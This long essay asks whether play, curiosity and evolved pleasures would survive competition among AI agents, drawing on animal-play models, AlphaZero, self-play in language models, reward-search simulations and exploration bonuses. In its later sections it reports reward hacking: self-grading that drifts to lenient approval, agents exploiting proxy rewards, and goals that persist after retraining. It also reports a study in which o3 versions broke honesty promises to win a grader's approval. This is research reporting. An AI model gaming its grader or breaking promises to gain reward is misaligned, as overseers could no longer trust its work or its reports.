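Poor food removes play from all four versions. A successful forage has to bring in at least 3 to 5 units, depending on the version, for play to stay above 5 percent. Generous food from a parent also removes play in the gazelle and wildcat versions, because an animal that can reach 150 units mostly by resting gains little from practice. Surplus resource theory would predict more play in such comfortable conditions.

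The model's main weakness as an explanation of real animals is its assumption that play is safe. Mallpress and Špinka acknowledge that playing animals can be dangerously inattentive, as young South American fur seals are. In the dolphin version, play falls below 5 percent once its risk exceeds 0.001, half the risk of foraging. The model also does not explain why animals would practice by playing, since a dull drill assigned the same numbers would do equally well. Mallpress and Špinka suggest that varied movements may train several abilities at once and prepare an animal for the unexpected.

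### Useless play that spreads

Play might not need any benefit to persist. *To play or not to play* (Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt, 2015) simulated a population of animals that foraged when their energy fell below a threshold and otherwise rested. Each animal reproduced once, asexually. Their foraging success depended on their skill and on the remaining food, which ran down during each generation and returned for the next. The simulation then added a mutant that sometimes played. The mutant learned nothing from playing, which used energy and carried a higher risk of death than resting.

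Play spread through the whole population anyway, although each animal played only a little. A player harms itself, but it also uses up food that its rivals need, and they may lose more than it does. Biologists call this spite. Suppose that playing reduces an animal's own offspring by 2 percent and those of its nonplaying rivals by 3 percent. Every animal has fewer young, but players make up a larger share of the next generation, so selection favors play.

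This result weakens Sharpe and colleagues' argument about meerkats, that play must be useful if it has drawbacks. Spite probably does not explain most play in nature. In a large population, the food one player wastes makes so little difference to each rival that the player gains almost no relative advantage. Spite is more plausible where a few animals compete for the same limited supply.

When Auerbach and colleagues let play improve foraging, it spread quickly and the animals spent more and more time on it. Then the population of players collapsed and play disappeared, probably because skilled foragers with large appetites exhausted the food they all depended on. Play lasted in these simulations only when it was useless, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition simply removes waste. Bostrom's work-only agents would have the advantage he describes if hobbies held back only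 the agents that had them. If hobbies also used up a scarce resource that rivals needed, the outcome would be harder to predict.

### A hungry season and a lost capacity

Scarcity suppresses play in individuals. Squirrel monkeys in Amazonia play less in the dry season, and adult chimpanzees almost stop when good fruit is scarce, but both keep the ability to play and do so more when conditions improve. One troop of squirrel monkeys went ten weeks without social play, but this does not show that its members were unable to play.

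A lineage has lost the capacity to play only when its members would not play even if they were safe and well fed. The silent crickets of Hawaii have lost the capacity to sing in this sense. An ordinary male could stop singing for a night and start again the next, but a male with silent wings cannot sing even where there are no flies. Mallpress and Špinka's model includes both kinds of change. An animal's reserves rise and fall during its life, and its best strategy may be to stop playing while they are low. If foraging becomes permanently less rewarding, the best strategy itself changes, and selection may favor animals that never play.

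Mallpress and Špinka cite research suggesting that some rodent species permanently lost forms of play that their ancestors had. But primates have kept play through many lean seasons. Reconstructions of the primate family tree in Lewis (2003), *A Comparative Analysis of Play Behaviour in Primates and Carnivores*, suggest that social play is the oldest form of play in the group. Howler monkeys eat large amounts of plant food that is hard to digest, which limits their play, yet Baldwin and Baldwin (1978), in *Exploration and play in howler monkeys (Alouatta palliata)*, still recorded 15 to 30 minutes of social play a day among young juveniles.

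Play probably persists partly because animals adjust when they play to their conditions. An animal that stops playing when it is hungry avoids much of the harm play would do in bad times, so selection against play is weaker. But selection can preserve play for its benefits only if animals sometimes play. If food stayed scarce for long enough, mutations could damage the capacity to play without affecting survival.

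An AI agent that stopped exploring or joking when it was short of computing time, and started again later, would resemble a squirrel monkey in the dry season. Bostrom fears an outcome closer to that of the silent crickets, in which types without the trait replace those with it. In his scenario of lasting subsistence, resources might never become plentiful, so an agent could maintain a capacity for play that it never used. A rival without that capacity would save whatever resources it took to maintain.

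## AlphaZero and its successors: practice without play

In Mallpress and Špinka's model, dull drills would work as well as play does, and engineers have built drills of this kind. The most famous one trained AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) in 2017 by playing against itself. It started with random moves and was given only the rules of each game.

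### How AlphaZero trained

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network produces a probability for every legal move, written p, and an estimate of the final result, written v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop of three steps:

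1. Before each move, the program explores 800 possible continuations. It favors moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far and moves it has seldom tried. The share of continuations that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
2. The program picks a move at random according to π, then does the same for the other side, and so on to the end of the game. The result, z, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
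3. Training adjusts the network so that v comes closer to z and p comes closer to π. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

In the third step, training reduces this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the result poorly, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

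Because the search looks ahead, its move probabilities, π, are usually a better guide than the network's own, p. As the network learns to make the same choices without searching, the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves. The network also learns from the results of finished games to predict who will win, and the search uses those predictions to choose moves.

To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. Some 5,000 specialized chips generated the games and 64 more updated the network. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the final evaluation the program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about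 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. It also won 91.2 percent of its games against a champion shogi program and 61 percent against DeepMind's earlier Go program. Go took the longest to learn, at 34 hours in the first version and 13 days in the final one.

### Why an equal opponent is a good teacher

A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so the results don't show which moves were better. A player who wins every game has the same problem. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, and its opponent improves at exactly the same pace as it does, so nobody has to plan a series of lessons.

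The same reasoning applies to exercises. Many language models learn by attempting a problem several times, and training then reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1 percent of the time when each has a 50 percent chance of success, but 92 percent of the time when each has a 1 percent chance.

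Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, build this into the reward for a model that sets exercises. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, an exercise earns

1 − 2|r − ½|

The reward is 1 for an exercise that the solver gets right half the time and 0 for one it always or never gets right.

An equal opponent is not always enough, because a copy of the learner has the same blind spots. For some games, developers therefore train the learner against a league of different opponents.

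### Randomized physics and generated tasks

Many skills don't involve an opponent. OpenAI's robot hand Dactyl learned in a computer simulation to turn a Rubik's cube without dropping it. The writer Gwern Branwen describes the method in *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*. The engineers changed the simulation's physical settings in every practice episode, so no fixed routine would work. The network had to infer from its first movements how this particular hand and cube behaved, and then adapt. It could then control a real hand without further training, because the real hand was just one more variation.

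This resembles play as "training for the unexpected", but a playful animal puts itself into awkward positions. Dactyl's engineers decided what would vary and by how much, so the network had no practice with surprises they hadn't thought to include.

Other researchers automated the choice of tasks. POET (2019) used an evolutionary search to develop stretches of terrain and the agents that had to cross them, and both improved together. But Liu, Yu and colleagues point out in *SPADE* (2026) that early systems of this type could vary only a few features that their designers had chosen, such as the layout of a maze. Language models can write entirely new tasks as computer programs.

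### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a single language model set problems and solve them. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and the program is run to find the output. As solver, it sees part of this material and has to supply the rest: the output, an input that gives a certain output, or a program that fits several examples. Python then checks the answer. The only example the researchers supplied at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.

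The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is 1 − r, where r is the solver's success rate. This reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favors moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, while four in eight give only 0.5.

The method still raised the average scores of models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across tests of coding and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in mathematics and 5.0 in coding, although it had practiced only on code.

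Longer training exposes a weakness in rewards that depend only on difficulty. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When the problem setter was rewarded only for difficulty, it came to produce long, convoluted statements. More than 80 percent of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original theorems. Working on these problems did little to help the solver with the theorems the researchers wanted to prove.

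Bailey and colleagues therefore added a guide, a third copy of the model that scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds of self-play, their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem. Self-play also solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, which is more impressive. The guide raised the projected final success rate only slightly, from 65.5 to 67.1 percent.

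Liu and colleagues built SPADE, a system that generates whole games. One model writes a game as a Python program, adds a hint, and plays the game with and without the hint. If the hint makes no difference, the game is probably too easy or impossible, so the designer role gets a higher reward when the hint helps. It also gets a higher reward for games that the player role wins 40 to 60 percent of the time. Training on these games raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average over eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on the best fixed set of tasks. Most of the gain was in reasoning puzzles, and competition mathematics hardly improved.

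SPADE still depends on people for new ideas. The designer role reads fresh human-written documents, such as science textbooks and web pages, before writing each set of games. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents, a measure of the games' variety fell from 0.68 to 0.04.

Yoshiyama and colleagues' method lets a model practice just before a hard task. An 8-billion-parameter model receives one difficult programming problem, writes easier related exercises, trains on them and then attempts the original. For a problem about the greatest common divisors of groups of numbers, it practiced finding a number that divides many items in a list. When the model had no way to check answers to the original problem, practicing raised its share of correct answers by 35 percentage points. The gains disappeared on problems the model had almost no chance of solving before practicing.

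### When no program can check the answers

In each of these systems, a program checks the practice answers, even if nothing checks the final one. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds that self-play works remarkably well with such a check. Without one, learning can go wrong in several ways.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed a filter from a system much like Absolute Zero. Such a system normally runs each proposed program twice and discards it if it crashes or gives two different outputs. With this filter, the model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 percent under all four combinations of rewards they tried.

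Two of these combinations rewarded the solver when its answers agreed with each other, and it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In the other two, Python still judged the answers, but the practice set filled with programs whose output was ambiguous or changed from run to run. With the filter in place, the model could learn from agreement alone. Sound exercises therefore mattered more than perfect marking in these experiments.

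Partial credit can also mislead. *PhysEvolve* (2026) describes a model that practiced physics problems and earned some reward for nearly correct answers. On one type of problem, its average reward was 0.373 over 100 rounds, but it never gave an exact answer. On others, it often gave stock answers, such as an initial velocity of zero.

A model that grades its own work can increase its reward by doing better work or by grading more leniently, and ordinary training doesn't favor better work over lenient grading. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the simplest version of self-grading drifted toward approving almost everything. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps.

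For tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing, a separate judge model can supply the reward. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge limits progress because the solver cannot learn distinctions the judge cannot make. They train the judge too, on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer the solver builds from smaller parts should usually be better than one it writes in a single attempt.

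Chu and colleagues' system scored 8.0 points higher than rival methods on open-ended tasks and kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the rivals got worse after two. One of these rivals was G-Zero, which *G-Zero* (2026) had presented as proof that models can improve through internal feedback alone. Their result is encouraging, but their judge started out as an existing model built to score answers, so the system did not develop its standards from nothing.

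### Gwern's kitten

Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that even if practice is necessary, most AI agents will never have to do any. He gives the example of a kitten that trips over its own paws as it pounces. An adult cat that hunted like this would starve, so the kitten has to learn while others still feed it. It needs this practice only because nobody can copy a trained adult brain into a kitten's skull and the cat genome cannot hold everything an adult has learned.

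A robot cat, or "catbot", would not have this problem. Its makers could copy the same trained weights into every new body. Each catbot would then need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its own legs, as Dactyl adjusts to a particular hand. If this failed, the catbots could pool their raw experience and keep training the network they share.

The argument is convincing when the skill stays the same and the bodies are nearly alike. But it assumes that play is practice, and the best field evidence for this comes from dolphins in a single bay. If play also builds bonds between particular animals, copying a skill would not replace it, because no other animal has that bond to copy.

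Agents still need practice in new circumstances. Dactyl could adapt to a real hand because that hand resembled the simulated ones, but a network that controls a hand would have to learn to control legs. Silver and colleagues had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Yoshiyama and colleagues' results suggest that even a fully trained model can benefit from practice when it faces a hard problem. Practice may be less necessary against new rivals, at least in a game with fixed rules, since AlphaZero beat Stockfish without training against it.

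But one copy can practice for all the others, so each copy's share of the computation is small. AlphaZero's chess training took about 46,000 chip-hours, or less than three minutes on one chip for each of a million copies. Bostrom's argument that hobbies would die out therefore applies only weakly to practice that agents inherit. Competing developers would probably keep their weights secret, so each might have to repeat the training, but only once per skill. Competition could thus preserve practice as a specialized job that most agents never do.

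### A free-play period for agents

Gwern has also proposed giving agents something closer to play. Dactyl begins each episode with a cube in its hand and loses reward if it drops it. It might learn a lot by stretching and shaking its fingers for a few seconds, but the training punishes any such experiment. Gwern's solution is to set all rewards to zero for the first n steps of each episode. If an episode has T steps and r₁ is the reward at the first step, ordinary training tries to increase

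r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and training with free play tries to increase only

r_{n+1} + … + r_T

Free-play actions earn no reward directly, but training reinforces the ones that provide information that raises the agent's reward later. The agent would learn for itself which experiments are worth making. A robot arm in a warehouse might try out movements for a few minutes after someone switched it on, and then be ready for work.

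The effects of some mistakes would outlast the free-play period. A dropped cube stays on the floor, and a humanoid robot that flailed its arms could break things. Gwern suggests resetting the simulation afterward, or varying the length of the period so that the agent learns to check whether it can safely experiment. He proposes that half of the episodes have no free play, and that a five-minute game of robot soccer might start with about ten seconds of it.

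Gwern wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried this. Bradly Stadie and colleagues did something close to it in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They gave an agent several episodes in each new environment and ignored the rewards from the first few when they updated it. Their agents could explore for whole episodes, while Gwern's would explore only at the start of one. Yoshiyama and colleagues' method is less similar. It also puts practice before the real attempt, but it gives separate rewards for the exercises.

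Gwern compares his free-play period to the protected play of childhood, but his agents would explore only because exploring had led to more reward later, not for its own sake. Their exploration might still meet Burghardt's second criterion as spontaneous behavior.

### What engineers kept and what they dropped

Engineers made AlphaZero's practice even safer than play, since losing a game does the program no harm. But Absolute Zero's model writes real programs, so Zhao and colleagues block the parts of Python that could damage the computer.

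Animals vary the difficulty of their play by self-handicapping, and engineers also kept a faint counterpart of this in AlphaZero's training. In practice games, the program adds random noise to its move probabilities and sometimes chooses a move that its search ranked lower. This takes it into positions it would otherwise never reach. In matches, it always plays the move its search explored most.

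Role reversal is useful but optional. Young male dolphins take turns playing the female, and AlphaZero plays both sides of the board. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a model that both writes and solves planning problems, and argues that each role improves the other. But when Yoshiyama and colleagues trained both roles on the same set of adjustable weights, the roles interfered with each other, so the team gave each role its own small set on top of a shared model.

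Engineers left out the motivation to play. A meerkat pup starts a game when it is well fed and stops when it has had enough, whereas AlphaZero starts when someone runs the program. Its reward is a number in an update rule that would work the same way whether or not anything enjoyed the game. Its practice games are also complete games under the real rules, so apart from the added noise they hardly differ from serious ones. This training is very nearly the dull drill that would satisfy Mallpress and Špinka's model.

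The proposer in a language model's self-play comes closer to a playful animal, because it is rewarded for finding tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, whether or not they are useful. But the proposer is temporary. After training, Yoshiyama and colleagues use only the solver on the real problem.

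## Simulated foragers with evolved rewards: why animals have pleasures and designers may not need them

AlphaZero's training rewards only winning, which is the result its makers wanted. Natural selection favors animals that leave descendants, but Bostrom's sperm bank example suggests that it did not give people a strong wish for descendants. Instead, people and other animals like sweet food, sex and play. These likings are motivational proxies, meaning that an animal wants something for its own sake because wanting it used to lead to more offspring.

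### Why animals don't simply want descendants

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that we evolved proxies because we don't fully understand how the world works. They show that if we did, a desire for descendants alone would beat any set of desires that also included food and sex. But nobody is born knowing, for example, that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 percent chance of leading to a birth, or how that chance varies with health and age. Mutation and selection can easily strengthen or weaken an urge, such as a liking for carrots, but would have far more trouble building a table of such probabilities, or the chemistry of vitamin A, into a brain.

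In their model, a person decides whether to eat. Let p be the chance of surviving to reproduce after eating, and q the chance after not eating. The ideal rule is to eat whenever p − q is above zero, but the person has only an estimate of this difference, δ. If survival is worth 1 to the person and eating brings a pleasure of y, the person eats when

y + δ > 0

With perfect estimates, the best value of y is zero. But suppose years of plenty have led people to underrate the risk of famine. A meal would raise their chance of survival by 0.04, but they estimate that eating it would lower that chance by 0.01. They would skip the meal if eating gave them no pleasure, but a pleasure of 0.03 is enough to make them eat. If a lion is guarding the food and they estimate a loss of 0.2, the same pleasure is too small to change their decision.

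Evolution should therefore attach pleasure to things whose benefits an animal can't work out for itself. Play is a good candidate. A young male dolphin can't discover from experience that herding games help him father calves, because his youth is over by the time he has any. Samuelson and Swinkels also cite Arthur Robson's argument that descendants are a poor guide for learning, because nobody has enough children to tell from their number which foods are best.

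According to *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), the evidence favors the view that animals have a built-in motive to explore and play, rather than doing so only because it has led to food before. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new place before they eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children start exploring soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it brings rewards. The appeal of exploring also doesn't fade when no food follows, as a learned link with food would.

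A built-in motive can outlive its use for the same reason. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that past selection shaped the design of organisms, so their behavior suits the present only as far as the present resembles the past. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins do not start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

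### Foragers that open empty boxes

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulated animals to find out which proxies selection would favor. Their agents learn by reinforcement. After each step, an agent receives a number, the reward r, and updates its estimate Q of how much future reward each action will bring:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + 0.99 · max Q(s′, b)]

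Here s is the agent's situation, a is its action and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term is the agent's estimate for the best action available next, and α sets how fast the agent learns. The rule doesn't include fitness, which the researchers measured separately by counting how often the agent ate. They then searched for the reward function whose agents ate most over their lifetimes.

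In one experiment, food and water were in different corners of a six-by-six grid. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalized hungry agents by 0.05 when they were thirsty and by 0.01 when they were not, and every function that beat the best function based only on food also penalized thirst. When the thirst penalty was too large, agents drank often but ate too little.

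The other experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate on the step right after opening the box. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but their positions varied between agents, so each agent had to learn its own route.

The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. These were the best reward functions:

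| Agent's situation | Food throughout | Food only late in life |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other time | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.05 |

Both functions give a higher reward for opening a box, even an empty one, than for doing nothing in particular. When food came late, agents with the best function spent the first half of their lives running between empty boxes and opening them, and they ate at a nearly steady rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best food-only reward had no reason to open boxes before food appeared at step 10,000, so they had to start learning then. Even afterward, they tended to wait beside one box, while the others ate from both.

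The search included the food-only functions, so the winning function could not have scored below them. What the winning function rewarded is more informative. The researchers made this outcome possible by letting rewards depend on the state of the boxes, and they chose how fast the boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The experiment therefore shows how selection could produce a taste for useless activity, but not that it did so in any animal. Some of the other functions made agents open boxes even more often, and those agents missed meals.

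The box opening resembles play because it has no immediate use and earns a reward of its own. But it clearly fails Burghardt's fifth criterion, since these agents are hungry throughout their "childhood".

Rewards that only speed up learning, and whose influence fades with experience, would not have worked as well here. Singh and colleagues explain that the habit of opening boxes might have died out before there was anything in them. They add that a reward for food alone would eventually produce the best behavior, given a long enough life, unchanging surroundings and a suitable learning method. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* also lists short lives, changing environments and environments that differ from one agent to the next as conditions in which a search for better rewards is especially useful.

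### A bird, a worm and three corridors

If proxies make up for an agent's limitations, they should become less useful as those limitations disappear. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with a simulated bird. The bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

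The bird can see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it can plan four steps and the worm is seven steps away, none of its plans reaches the worm. With a reward for food alone, every action looks equally good, so it moves at random. The researchers therefore searched over rewards of this form:

β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bird gets half of β₂ for repeating an action after two steps and 99 percent of it after 100 steps. A positive β₂ therefore rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done lately, so it keeps moving around the corridors until the worm is close enough to plan for.

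The benefit of this proxy depended on how far ahead the bird could plan. A bird that could not plan at all moved randomly under any reward. With intermediate planning, the proxy helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. A bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead behaved perfectly when rewarded only for food, so no other reward could improve on it.

Poor eyesight creates a need for the proxy even when planning is unlimited. In another version, the bird sees the worm only when it is in the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. Singh and colleagues report how many worms such birds ate in 10,000 steps:

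| Reward | β₁ (food) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for food did much worse than one that wandered at random. Its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found food before, but the next worm was always somewhere else. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of food, yet it produced about 375 times as many meals as the reward for food alone.

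Bostrom's argument assumes that agents without hobbies outcompete agents with them. In this simulation, an agent interested only in food would lose badly to one that keeps exploring. But Sorg and colleagues also built a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked and used this in its plans. In runs of 200,000 steps, it ate about 1,150 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with about 745 for the bird with the best proxy. Competition would favor the bird with memory if memory took few resources.

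A useful proxy can also be a dislike. In a third task, the bird's route passed through a dark room where it couldn't tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for food, the bird kept going in and coming out on the same side, and ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward penalized places where the bird's predictions often failed, so the bird took the long way around and ate about 90, nearly as many as the best possible detour would yield. The same reward function also worked well in another world, where a large fan blew the bird off course.

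Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would need no proxies, so proxies have less room to help as agents improve. Their results fit this, but they come from very small worlds.

### The case for doing without pleasures

Unlike natural selection, designers can state the goal directly and give an agent the computation and memory it needs to pursue that goal without a proxy reward. AlphaZero, for example, received no reward for capturing pieces or trying new openings.

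Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic for humanity, take this further in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book. They write that the chess program Stockfish is neither happy nor sad, yet it plays better than any human. In their account, pain probably began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from harm. It then became a general signal not to repeat whatever had just happened, and was later tied to predictions about what would hurt.

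An AI could choose its actions using predictions alone, without pleasure or pain. When a plan turns out worse than expected, the program corrects its estimate and chooses differently next time, and a painful feeling would add nothing. Such an AI would also have no reason to give itself pleasures. People open car doors to get in and out of cars, and a drug that made opening them delightful would not help anyone get their shopping done. Such a pleasure could also lead to worse choices, just as a chess player who becomes fond of pawns will protect them when it would be better to give them up. Soares and Yudkowsky apply the same reasoning to curiosity and boredom.

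Stockfish is good evidence that a program can be competent without enjoyment, but weaker evidence that it can do without proxies of every kind. It can't calculate most games to the end, so it has to estimate the chance of winning from the positions it reaches. Its developers can correct this proxy when it leads to losses, whereas an animal's taste for sugar stays the same however much the animal learns about nutrition.

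### Why proxies may appear anyway

The simplest reply is that real agents always have limits. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), a later paper in the same line of research, states that all reinforcement learning agents are bounded in practice by their computation, their data or how they represent the world. Planning takes much more computation as an agent looks further ahead. The bird has five possible actions, so there are 625 sequences of four actions but 390,625 sequences of eight. A planner can skip most of these on a grid of nine squares, but not in a world with billions of situations.

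Rewards are also often sparse. An agent that gets no reward until it finishes a long task has little to learn from before then, so designers commonly reward intermediate steps, and some add a bonus for novelty. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that in some environments even slightly confusing means with ends leads to the worst possible result.

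Suppose a goal is worth 100 points, but an agent can reach it only about once in 1,000 steps, for an average of roughly 0.1 points a step. On the way, it passes through a stage where it loses 1 point a step. To encourage progress, the designer awards 5 points for each step at that stage. The agent now earns the most reward by staying there forever, even though it still loses 1 point a step by the designer's standard. Agents that opened boxes instead of eating made a milder version of this mistake.

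Training can also give agents proxy goals that nobody chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Some of these preferences survive retraining. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them to reach a different one. They then gave 108 agents choices between two objects, in 276 combinations. The retrained agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the new goal did not share them. The old preference seems to have outlived its use, but training never penalized it. The mazes in this part of the study contained only one object during training,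 so a leftover preference for crosses never reduced an agent's reward.

A chatbot's habits can spread in a similar way. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains why its models began to mention goblins so often. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also tended to favor answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, but the habit spread beyond it. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than the previous model. The investigation found a habit of speech, and there is no evidence that the models had goblins as a goal.

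Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a language model to maximize its score in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The model also became more selfish in unrelated tests, such as dividing money with a stranger. Soares and Yudkowsky concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They doubt only that the models would end up with human pleasures.

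Training may instead produce something closer to a wish for descendants. It selects for whatever the grader scores highly, so a model that aims at the grader's approval directly pursues what it was selected for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this aim in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

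A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning that pursuing a goal directly is worthwhile once an agent understands its situation well enough. But the test doesn't show whether the model values approval as an end or seeks it to protect some other goal. A grader's approval is also only a proxy for what the developers want.

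### Reward is not the same as pleasure

None of these experiments measured feelings. As in AlphaZero's training, the reward was a number in an update rule. Foragers that opened empty boxes received −0.01, which was still negative but better than the usual −0.05. Adding 0.05 to every reward would make the number for opening a box positive without changing which behavior is best, although it could change how the agent explores while it learns. We therefore can't tell from the numbers whether such an agent plays for pleasure, plays for relief, or feels nothing.

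Singh and colleagues write that their results explain why evolution would make play and exploration pleasant, by which they mean rewarding. The results do explain why selection might build in a motive to play, but not why the motive should come with a feeling. Even in people, how much someone wants to do something can differ from how much they enjoy it. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, start from reports that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. They argue that evolution may have separated the value that guides a choice from the enjoyment that follows, because this leads to better decisions over time.

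Competition could therefore preserve a drive to explore in agents with limited memory and foresight, as it would in the bird that can't see its worm. Those agents would be eudaemonic in Bostrom's sense only if they were also conscious and enjoyed the search.

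## Montezuma's Revenge: curiosity as a reward, and what became of it

In the 2010s, engineers gave much larger agents a drive like the one that helped the simulated bird find worms. For years they tested such drives on one video game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player steers a figure through a maze of rooms full of traps.

DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play Atari 2600 games from only the screen and the score, and it played roughly half of them better than people. But after 200 hours of playing Montezuma's Revenge, it had not scored a point, according to *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

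### Why random play fails

DQN started by pressing buttons at random and learned to repeat whatever brought points. This works when points come every few seconds, but in Montezuma's Revenge even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*).

DQN chose among 18 actions every four frames. If only one action were right at each of ten choices in a row, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The game is easier than that, and random agents find the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leave the room once every few million. Some later programs reached about 2,500 points without a special exploration method. But each further reward requires another long sequence of moves, and a single mistake can kill the character.

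*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) observes that human players have an advantage because they bring common sense to any new game. Someone who sees a key and a locked door can guess what to do, whereas DQN had to discover by accident that keys were useful.

### Rewards for novelty, surprise and learning

An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from while the score stays at zero. At each step, the agent receives

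r = e + β · i

where e is the reward from the game, i is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate i.

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in the same situation. If N is the number of earlier visits, the bonus is proportional to 1/√N. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, used

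0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

A brand-new screen therefore earned 0.5, a screen seen once before earned about 0.05, and a screen seen 100 times earned 0.005.

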